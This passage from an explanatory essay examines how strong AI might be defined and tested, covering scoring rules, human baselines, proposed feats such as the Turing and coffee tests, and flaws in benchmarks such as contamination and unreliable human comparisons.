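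Real work falls between these extremes. Hendrycks and colleagues note that understanding a film takes vision, hearing and working memory together, and they compare a mind to an engine whose worst parts limit its power. That comparison fits awkwardly with their use of an average. Khoja and Hiscott describe a system as "arguably only as strong as its weakest link". Scoring systems by their weakest link can correctly predict that a system will fail, but it is a poor way to measure progress because it would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero and hide all the improvement between them.

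Averaging is reasonable when one capacity can stand in for another. A student who has forgotten a formula can sometimes derive it, and a language model can make up for a lack of long-term memory by keeping a lot of text in its context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They acknowledge that people use this one to help models handle large codebases, for example, but say that it takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated information. A strength may therefore make up for a weakness in a short task but not in a long one.

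The weakest-link rule would also give strange results for people. Someone blind from birth might score zero for visual processing, and the rule would then imply, absurdly, that they have no general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues avoid this by saying that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. Dividing the capacities more finely makes the problem worse, since hardly anyone is good at everything. If musical judgement counted as a separate capacity, for example, a tone-deaf professor would score zero overall.

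The same issue arises within a single capacity. If a model counts objects correctly sometimes but not reliably, whether it can count at human level depends on which standard is used. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind paper, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on 544 easy questions, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four closely related ones. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a whole family. Twelve of the models succeeded at least once in 98.5% to 100% of the families, but their scores for consistent success ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

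Nobody yet knows how much a weakness in each capacity harms a system's performance in practice. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with complicated dealings between people, but they say researchers still need to test these connections. Until they do, any formula for combining the ten scores is largely a guess.

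### Whose level?

Definitions of AGI differ greatly in the people they use for comparison. Translating a letter from Polish into English is a good example:

- **A well-educated adult.** Hendrycks and colleagues test what well-educated people can frequently do. Most educated English speakers don't know Polish, so the task wouldn't be on the test.
- **Adults with upper secondary education.** Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. In an English-speaking country, the typical member of this sample couldn't translate the letter at all, and a very bad translation would be enough to do better.
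- **Skilled adults.** By Morris and colleagues' standard, the system would have to compete with people who know both languages.
- **Top experts.** Todd describes a milestone from the forecasting group AI Futures, a system at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It would have to match the best professional translators, and the best surgeons and tax lawyers in the thinking parts of their work.
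- **All of humanity together.** This system would have to translate between any two languages that anyone knows. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly reject such a standard, which they call a "superhuman aggregate".

Todd prefers to compare AI with specialists, because employers don't hire people at random. That comparison is sensible for predicting whether AI will replace workers. But no single person has the skills of every profession, so an ordinary educated adult is a more natural comparison when asking whether a system has most human cognitive capacities.

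A test that requires only a child's level of skill can still be hard to pass if it covers everything a child can do. In September 2026, after OpenAI's president had said that the company's Astra model began "the AGI era", the computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. A system could beat experts at most tasks and still fail this test. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's definition, which Todd quotes, is nearly as broad. It requires AI to be at least as good as humans at "nearly all" cognitive things, but doesn't specify which humans.

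### DeepMind's three profiles

Burnell and colleagues would give the same tasks to the AI system and to their sample of adults, then work out what percentage of the people the system beats in each of the ten faculties. The result is a cognitive profile with ten percentiles and no overall total. They describe three examples:

- **Below the median in at least one faculty.** The system has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations.
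- **Above the median in all ten.** It matches at least half of the sample in every faculty and will probably do well in many real situations.
- **At the 99th percentile in all ten.** It can match almost anyone in the sample at anything the tests measure, though Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

They consider a still stricter standard, beating the best person in the sample in every faculty, but point out that it is hard to say how uncertain a maximum is. The standard would also depend on how many people took part, since the best of 10,000 people will usually be better than the best of 100.

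A percentile shows how a system ranks against people, which a percentage of correct answers does not. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning. People averaged 88.9%. Percentiles make such a gap visible, but they can also exaggerate it. If 95% of people answer every question on an easy test correctly, a system that makes one mistake falls into the bottom 5%.

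Being above the median in every faculty is also much harder than being an average person. Suppose that people's scores follow the usual bell curve and that scores in any two faculties correlate at 0.5, as verbal and spatial ability did in the invented example of factor analysis. Then about one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten faculties. Roughly one in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile in all ten, so a sample of a few thousand people would probably include no such person. The second profile therefore describes an unusually capable person, and the third an extremely rare one.

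The first profile includes both a chess engine and a system that is slightly below the median in attention but excellent at everything else. The working definition of strong AI separates the two, because the chess engine has hardly any of the ten faculties and the other system has nine. Burnell and colleagues ask whether a system matches the full generality of human intelligence, and they treat one clear weakness as enough to show that it doesn't.

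Their method avoids averaging across faculties, but it still has to combine task scores within each one. Recognising objects and understanding speech both belong to perception, so a good score on the first might hide a bad score on the second. Burnell and colleagues suggest either adding up the results or using item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates a test-taker's ability from which questions they answered correctly and how hard those questions were.

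### Tools and time

Few people can multiply two seven-digit numbers in their heads. Most educated adults can do it on paper, and anyone with a calculator can do it in seconds. A reader who commented on Todd's essay objected to all definitions based on human ability because what people can do varies enormously with the tools and time they have.

Burnell and colleagues say people should take the test under the same conditions as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't guarantee that the test measures the right capacity. If a history test lets both sides search the internet, it measures how well they search rather than what they remember. Taking away the tools can also be unfair to people. In the digit-span test, the participants might have done much better with a piece of paper.

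The boundary between an AI system and its tools is often unclear. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, partly because companies often don't reveal how their products work inside. They admit that a model's measured intelligence will then depend on its harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, but 99.9% with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning. One argument for the first harness is that it treats models from different companies alike, while one for the second is that people carry their reasoning from one moment to the next without special equipment.

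The person using a system may also supply part of the ability it appears to have. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticises Hendrycks and colleagues for not stating whether an ability counts if a system shows it only when prompted. An adult who could plan a holiday only when somebody asked for each step would seem to lack part of the ability to plan.

Time limits can change the result in either direction. Hendrycks and colleagues report that GPT-5 often took a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode, so a strict limit would have counted against it. But short tests favour a system that can't remember anything for long. Todd gives the example of organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, a job that takes more than a couple of days and that the models of early 2026 couldn't do. Collecting a human baseline for this job would take weeks, but a test that fits into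 an afternoon couldn't reveal the weakness.

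## Which feats have been proposed as proof of strong AI, and which have been done?

A tester can set a task that seems to need many capacities at once, rather than measuring each one separately, and see whether a machine can do it. People have proposed such feats since 1950. In September 2026, a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AGI Society compared the model with the best-known proposals and noted that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". The table lists the main proposals and the capacities that each seems to need most.

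| Test | Proposed by | What the system must do | Main capacities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Alan Turing, 1950 | Pass for a human in typed conversation | Language, general knowledge, social cognition |
| Lovelace test | Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci, 2001 | Create something its designers can't explain | Depends on what it creates |
| Employment test | Nils Nilsson, 2005 | Do the jobs that people are paid to do | Nearly all, including movement |
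| Coffee test | Usually credited to Steve Wozniak | Make coffee in a stranger's home | Perception, planning, motor control |
| Robot student test | Ben Goertzel | Take university classes and earn a degree | Learning, long-term memory, reasoning |
| Ten tasks | Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, 2024 | Do eight of ten tasks, from following a film to making a great discovery | Comprehension, writing, learning, reasoning |

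### Turing's imitation game

*Who are you?* (2026) describes Turing's original game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a woman and a man who pretends to be her. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In the version most researchers now use, the judge talks to a person and a machine and must decide which is the person. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of getting this right after five minutes. These numbers were only a forecast, though people often treat them as the pass mark.

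Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known modern experiments in 2025 and published them the following year as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Their judges were students in San Diego and people recruited online. Each judge spent five minutes chatting with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the human. A perfect imitation should be picked half the time. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56%, and ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's own sentences into questions, 23%.

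The two successful models had instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without this persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games. The persona didn't make the model more intelligent, so the difference must come from how it presented itself. A machine that answers every question correctly, instantly and in perfect paragraphs will probably fail, because no human answers that way.

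Judges also sometimes mistake real people for machines. In an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, each judge talked to only one partner and decided whether it was a person. Judges identified real people as human 66% of the time and the best version of GPT-4 as human 49.7% of the time.

UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that the models in the published study passed as human in 15-minute conversations as well as five-minute ones.

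Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a machine to do worse in Finnish because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the formal language. In May 2026, 36 participants each questioned a hidden person and ChatGPT 5.2, with no time limit. The researchers gave the model the description of the experiment that the human players received and let it write its own instructions, rather than writing a persona for it. This weakens the objection that the model's performance comes from the researchers' prompt. Seventeen participants identified the human, 16 picked the machine and three were undecided.

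Under a rule set in advance, the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. This rule is easier to meet in a small study, because chance is harder to rule out. With 36 games, the result is also compatible with judges who would be right about two times in three.

The judges' reasons are more informative than the score. Many took slang, missing commas and casual word forms as signs of a human, and were wrong more often than right when they relied on them. They seemed to do better when they used what they knew about the strengths and weaknesses of language models. The outcome therefore depends on the judges as well as the machine, and a model that passes this year could fail next year against people who have learned what to ask. The subject also affects the outcome. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model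 got the facts and the slang right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

The classic objection to the imitation game is that a machine could pass it by a trick. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every conversation that could fit into the time limit. It would pass by looking up replies, and nobody would call it intelligent. But no one could build it, because even if a judge had only 1,000 possible things to type at each of 20 turns, the machine would need replies for 10^60 conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A machine that actually passes therefore has to use a cleverer method, and Segersven and Henttonen think critics underestimate how much competence fluent conversation requires.

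A system can pass the Turing test without most human capacities. GPT-4.5 passed in early 2025, but even the later GPT-5 couldn't store new long-term memories and was weak at visual processing, two abilities that a typed conversation hardly tests.

### The Lovelace test

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci based a test on this remark. To pass, a system must produce something, such as a story, and its designers must be unable to explain how it did so from its structure, stored knowledge and basic functions. The system must also be able to repeat the process, and the result can't come from a hardware fault.

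This standard was clear for programs with hand-written rules. Bringsjord and Ferrucci could explain the stories produced by their own program, Brutus, because they had written its rules. The standard is much less clear for neural networks. The designers of a language model usually can't say why it gave a story one ending and not another, so almost everything it writes passes on a loose reading. Nothing passes on a strict reading, because the designers could in principle list every calculation that led from the request to the story.

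AGI Society attributes the evidence for this test, like that for Turing's, to earlier GPT models and not to Astra. Which reading of the test the paper used matters more than which model it cites. The result also depends as much on what the designers know as on what the machine can do. If researchers learned to trace a model's choices in detail, the model would stop passing even though it had not changed.

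Mark Riedl's revised version from 2014 avoids this problem. A judge asks for something specific, such as a story with a talking cat and an alien abduction, and decides whether the result meets the request. Chatbots now meet such requests every day, but writing to order is one ability among many.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, suggested measuring progress towards human-level AI by the share of ordinary jobs that machines can do acceptably. A machine that could do all of them would have every capacity that employers pay for. This would show more than strong AI requires, since no person can do every job.

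A partial pass is harder to interpret. Automatic lifts do the work of lift operators, but people don't consider them partly intelligent. If engineers built a special machine for each occupation, the share of jobs machines can do could rise a long way without any machine having broad abilities. Nilsson saw this and argued for general systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. The share also depends on whether we count occupations or workers. A machine that could drive every lorry would do only one of thousands of occupations but replace millions of workers.

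Researchers have begun to measure how much paid work AI can do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and had people judge whether a client would accept the results. The best agent succeeded in 2.5% of the projects as of October 2025, a result best read as a starting point. In September 2026, AGI Society quoted OpenAI's scores for Astra on two newer work tests, 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. The three percentages can't form a trend because they come from different tasks, but they suggest that the share of work AI can do depends heavily on which work the tester picks.

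OpenAI has its own test, GDPval, with tasks from 44 occupations, but the company published no GDPval result for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). This is surprising, since OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work.

A job also involves more than a series of separate tasks. An employee has to notice what needs doing, remember what happened last week and be reliable enough that nobody has to check everything. Few employers would keep someone who failed at half their work. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Astra could work alone for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%.

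Huxiu also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI system managed alone. The system fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave carelessly, and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Plenty of new shops lose money under human managers, so the loss alone doesn't prove much. The late rent and the leave approvals are better evidence, because they are failures of ordinary judgement that a test of separate tasks could easily miss.

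Employment figures are a poor substitute for such trials. According to Huxiu, a European Central Bank survey found that companies that used AI heavily were more likely than others to add staff, while employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than expected. Both could be true whether or not AI can do a whole job, because hiring also depends on demand, costs and how employers reorganise work.

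### The coffee test

A robot passes the coffee test if it can enter a house it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* notes that people often attribute the test to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Analytics India Magazine says that Goertzel proposed the test, and that Wozniak had said a robot that did this in a strange house would convince him that AI had arrived.

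The task is easy for most adults because they know a lot about kitchens. The robot has to find the coffee, guess that the filters are in the drawer under the machine, work out unfamiliar buttons and carry a full cup without spilling it. This takes perception, general knowledge and planning, as well as motor control, which the conversation tests don't measure.

A reader's comment on *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions* adds the rule that a robot taking the coffee test may not have a coffee maker built in, because "that is cheating". Even under this rule, a company could spend years training a robot only to make coffee, in thousands of kitchens. The robot would pass in a new house and might still be unable to boil an egg.

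Robots are improving quickly, though the published results cover only parts of the job. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a commentator's running list of AI advances, gives success rates for Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 from July 2026. Controlling a humanoid robot with a dexterous hand, the model unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%. It sealed a ziplock bag in 40% of attempts and tied a rubbish bag in 44%. A person who can unscrew a bulb can nearly always screw one in, so interpreting the 92% figure as we would for a person would overstate what the model can do.

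None of these trials is a coffee test, and failures add up over a longer job. Even a robot that succeeds at each step 92% of the time would get through ten steps only 43% of the time. It could do better by noticing its mistakes and trying again, though some mistakes, such as dropping the jug, don't allow a second try.

Failing the test doesn't prove much either, because any AI system without a body would fail it, even if it could explain clearly to a guest where to find the filters.

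### The robot student test

Goertzel's test is more demanding. Blockchain News' *Key tests confirming human level AGI* describes a machine that enrols at a university, attends classes with human students, joins in the discussions, does the coursework and earns a degree. The machine would need to learn new material and retain it for years, an ability on which GPT-5 scored zero.

No machine seems to have done this. The written part is probably the easiest. AGI Society lists scores for Astra of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Many of these problems are well beyond an undergraduate course. But a model that already knows the material doesn't have to learn anything from the lectures, so good marks wouldn't show that it could be taught.

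A fair version of the degree test would need a course on something that was not in the model's training data, such as a language that linguists have only just recorded. It would also need a rule on whether the developer could replace the model partway through. If a developer had enrolled GPT-4 on a four-year degree in autumn 2023, it would still be a student today and would be far out of date. If the developer had replaced it each time a better model appeared, several systems would each have completed part of the degree, and none would have shown that it could learn for four years.

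Universities also assume that students have the abilities of an ordinary adult, and test what they learn beyond those. They don't check whether a chemistry student can follow the plot of a film or find the right building, because nearly all of them can. A machine that earned a degree might lack those abilities, so its degree would be weaker evidence of general intelligence than the same degree is for a person.

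### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

At the end of 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if they can't. Both agree that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

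Marcus and Brundage's rules are meant to prevent a win by specialised systems without making the tasks impossible. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to a task, since people also prepare before they write a screenplay. The two suggest a rough limit of a million dollars of computation and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide the outcome, and may take months. The rules exclude tasks that need a body, partly so that the bet doesn't depend on advances in hardware.

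In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote on 3 September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Relevant evidence has appeared since then, and he may have judged some evidence differently than other people would. The bet is still open, so the table gives the closest evidence rather than a verdict.

| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh and answer questions about it | Open; GPT-5 was weak at keeping track of video in 2025 |
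| 2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Open; easier for a language model than film, because everything is in words |
| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of newspaper quality, with nothing invented | Open; fluent writing is the easier half |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Partial; Astra learned unfamiliar puzzle games |
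| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Open; one invented case is a failure |
| 6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Partial; agents have written very large programs, with faults |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-quality books, fiction and non-fiction, almost unaided | Open; no comparable success |
| 8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays, almost unaided | Open; no comparable success |
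| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-quality scientific discoveries, almost unaided | Arguable; an OpenAI model produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem |
| 10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Strong partial evidence; Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof |

The evidence for the fourth task comes from ARC-AGI-3, where Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. But those environments are small puzzles made for a test, while the task covers "almost any new video game", including fast action games and long adventures.

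The sixth feat requires code without bugs. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), though "not perfectly". Either would take a person weeks or months. Professional programmers rarely deliver 10,000 lines without a bug either, so this is one of several feats that set a higher standard than people normally expect of each other's work.

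The status of the ninth and tenth tasks has changed most since Marcus wrote. Within days, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The judges would have to decide whether such a result shifts a paradigm and whether mathematics counts as science for this purpose, since it has no Nobel Prize. They would also have to decide how much people contributed, because the task allows little or no human involvement.

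According to AGI Society, an unreleased OpenAI model found the proof, and Astra then turned it into a form that a computer could verify, so the two feats belong to different systems. Marcus and Brundage would probably allow this, because they rule out only "10 completely separate systems". But these results can't be used to credit a single model with the whole set.

For the tenth task, Marcus and Brundage later clarified that the system should correctly handle 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. But they also made the test easier by restricting it to proofs that rely mainly on results already available in computer-readable libraries.

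The pass mark is eight out of ten. Marcus and Brundage say that an ordinary adult might manage four of the tasks, that two need an expert, and that four push the limits of the most capable people. A system that did all of the first six would still need at least two from the last group, which almost no human could do. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, an article from a consultancy, objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. This seems right. A pass would be good evidence of strong AI, but a system could fail and still have most human capacities at about human level.

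The last group may be easier for machines than its label suggests, though. If judges accepted the mathematical results for tasks nine and ten, a system could reach eight by also doing the six ordinary and expert tasks, without writing a good novel. The outcome of the bet might then depend on whether a machine can watch a comedy and laugh in the right places.

A pass would still leave some capacities untested. Marcus and Brundage leave out movement, and none of the ten tasks requires a system to cooperate with people over a long period or to remember what it learned months earlier. Even the longest tasks need not test lasting memory, because a machine might finish in an afternoon a novel that would take a person months to write.

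### One feat or many

As Chollet argued about chess, a single feat shows much less about a machine than about a person, because the machine's developers may have prepared it for that feat alone. Companies also have a reason to prepare for a feat once it is famous.

A longer list of feats helps because it is harder to prepare a machine specially for all of them. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would, as quoted in Scientific American, "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". It would be hard to find one trick that worked for all five. The test would also be hard to run, and people could disagree about whether the machine had played office politics well.

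Marcus and Brundage's list has the same difficulty on a larger scale. At the limits they suggest, attempting all ten tasks could take ten million dollars and 100 person-weeks before judging begins. The judges would then have to compare several books and screenplays with the best human work, and critics already disagree about which human work is best.

Another solution is to keep the task secret. Bringsjord and John Licato proposed the Piaget-MacGyver Room, in which a machine has to pass any test that can be made from the objects in a room. Its engineers know the objects in advance but not the test. Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes a similar test for office work. A judge designs a job lasting several days, which might begin with training as a call-centre operator and continue with real calls. The machine has to do the job through an ordinary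 computer as well as a skilled person would. The developers don't know the job beforehand, so they can't build a system just for it. The machine also has to learn from its training and use feedback, which most of the older feats don't require.

But a few secret tasks can't establish breadth. Suppose a system can do 60% of the jobs that a judge might choose. It has a 60% chance of passing a test of one job, about a 22% chance with three jobs, and a 0.6% chance with ten, so passing all ten would be convincing. But if each job lasted three days, ten would take a month of work for the machine, the judge and the human professionals needed for comparison. Developers could also study the jobs afterwards, so testing the next system would require new ones.

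Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "G" in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test".

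## When does a good score show that a system has the capacity?

A tester sees what a system does on only a limited number of tasks. Saying that the system can reason or plan is a prediction about what it would do on many others. That prediction can be wrong, because a system can pass a test without having the capacity or fail one despite having it.

### Block's conversation machine

Ned Block's machine, which passes the Turing test by looking up stored replies, is the extreme case of a system that passes a test of intelligence without being intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines programmers who write out every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. The judge types a remark, and the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge's second remark, the machine looks for a conversation that begins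 with all three lines, and so on. The machine could seem witty or wise, but it only matches strings of letters. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

Block's argument doesn't depend on whether anyone could build such a machine, because it is about what intelligence is. If intelligence were just the capacity to reply sensibly, the machine would have it. It obviously doesn't, so Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. This conclusion is more modest than Searle's, which was that running a program is never enough for understanding. Block objects to one kind of program and allows that another kind might be intelligent.

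Block's conclusion is less of a problem for a performance-based definition of strong AI than it looks, because his machine can't do what a person can. After an hour it has nothing left to say, while a person who has talked sensibly for that long can carry on. The machine's ability ends where its makers' preparation ended, and a tester can discover this without looking inside, by continuing the conversation past that point. Block could reply with a machine that stores enough conversation to fill a lifetime. A performance-based definition would have to count that machine as a competent talker, which is a real weakness, though no tester will ever meet such a machine.

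Something close to Block's machine exists for ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games on which GPT-6 Astra did so well. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying moves recorded from human players. The program would have no moves to make on a game that nobody had recorded. The same score would be impressive from a system that had never encountered the games, so we can conclude little from a score until we know how the system's makers could have prepared for the test.

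### When the test is at fault

Interpreting failures requires the same caution. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone borrows the distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what someone knows or is able to do, and performance, which is what they do on a given occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence hasn't forgotten the grammar of English. Psychologists routinely allow for this difference when they study infants and animals, and Firestone argues that researchers should do the same for machines.

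Some image-recognition programs, for example, label a picture that looks like television static as a cheetah. The mistake doesn't prove that the programs see entirely differently from us, because they have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and "static" isn't on it. In a study by Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou, people who had to choose from a program's labels picked its answer more often than chance would predict.

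OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a more recent case. GPT-5.6 Sol had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics, but its official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%. OpenAI found that the harness was deleting the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games with a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old material. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only about a sixth as much text.

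OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming the test, but its explanation is convincing because changing the setup removed most of the failures on at least one game. No leading model had got past that game's first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the changed setup. Without such a demonstration, anyone could excuse any failure by claiming that the test hid the system's competence. Changing the harness also doesn't always help. Researchers at Duke University built one that raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

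### Test questions in the training data

A language model, like a student who has seen the exam paper, can get full marks without understanding the subject, because it trains on a large part of the public internet, including many published tests. Researchers call this contamination. Burnell and colleagues point out that many of the best existing benchmarks are entirely public.

Keeping the questions private prevents the simplest form of contamination, but not all of it. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the predecessors of ARC-AGI-3, consist of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. Models receive the colours as numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt neither explained the colour code nor named the test. According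 to *ARC-AGI-3*, this "strongly suggests" that Gemini's training included a lot of ARC material.

The slip doesn't show that Gemini had seen the private puzzles. The foundation suspects a subtler shortcut, which developers may have taken deliberately or by accident. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically, and train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the model still hasn't seen the private puzzles, but each one is fairly similar to something it has practised. People also practise for tests, so it would be harsh to call this cheating. But Chollet designed the puzzles to measure how a system copes with problems it has not practised, and they can't measure that after such training.

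ARC-AGI-2 shows how quickly scores can rise once people prepare for a test. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry in the ARC Prize competition, where systems must run offline, scored 91.25% on the private puzzles in December 2026, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Some of that improvement presumably came from better general-purpose models, but every team was also building a system for this one test.

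### Tests that measure something else

A test has construct validity if it measures the capacity its designers say it measures. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined the construct validity of language-model benchmarks, using 29 expert reviewers to assess 445 benchmarks published at leading conferences. About half were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, but did not clearly define it, so nobody can check whether the questions require it.

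Even a clear definition doesn't help if the questions are a poor sample of what it covers. Bean and colleagues found that 27% of the benchmarks relied on material chosen for convenience, such as questions from existing exams. They give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how the model would handle large, awkward numbers.

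A question can also require abilities other than the one it is meant to test. If a logic puzzle requires the answer in a complicated format, a model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong receives the same mark as one that can't solve it. The digit-span test has the opposite problem, since a model can pass the forward version by copying the digits. The score doesn't show either problem, but testers can look for both by giving the model several different tests of the same capacity and checking whether the results agree.

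### Results that change from run to run

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Burnell and colleagues say results can differ "wildly" between repetitions, especially on tasks with many steps. Small changes in a question can also affect results. In *Humanity's First Exam*, even the best models were less reliable across closely related questions than their single answers suggested.

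Most researchers don't measure this uncertainty. Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest couldn't tell whether the top model was better or had scored higher by chance.

The settings a tester chooses can also have odd effects. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. On the standard harness, the model predictably scored higher with more effort, with 17.5% at low, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at the maximum. But with private reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2%, twice its score at low effort. This may be because the standard harness keeps only what the model writes in its visible notes, and a model without private reasoning has to do all its thinking there. Or the difference may be partly due to chance.

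Chance is hard to rule out because the official scores come from only 55 games. If a model could only win or lose each game, a score of 62.7% would estimate its performance on similar games with a margin of error of about 13 points. Partial credit makes the real margin somewhat smaller, and comparisons between two models that play the same games are more reliable. Even so, a difference of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better.

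### Too few people to compare with

To call a score human-level, we need to know how people do on the same test. Some tests have no human results. Hendrycks and colleagues define 100% as the level of a well-educated adult, but they did not set that figure by testing a sample of adults. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing attempts to measure progress towards AGI lack robust comparisons with people.

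Other tests have human results from very few people. The foundation's report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that the two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. Their scores show that the puzzles are solvable, but two people are too few to estimate how an average adult would do.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation recruited 486 members of the public, but only ten people tried each game. It accepted a game if at least two of them completed every level. A game that only one person in five could complete would have about a 62% chance of being accepted. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

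GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the private games seems well short of human level if people score 100%. But if the average person would score less than 48% on those games, Astra was already well ahead, even on the harness that suited it worse.

### Substitutes for a missing capacity

A system can sometimes pass a test of one capacity by using another. Hendrycks and colleagues describe such "capability contortions", as when a long context window is used in place of lasting memory. If a user pastes in a year of correspondence, the model can answer questions about any of the letters and appear to remember them. The next day it can't answer those questions unless somebody pastes the letters in again. A search engine can similarly hide a model's tendency to make up facts.

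A tester can avoid this problem by removing the substitute. Hendrycks and colleagues include tasks in which the system has to recall something after a delay, or keep applying a user's correction over time without a reminder. If the system is tested in a new conversation that starts empty, a long context window doesn't help it.

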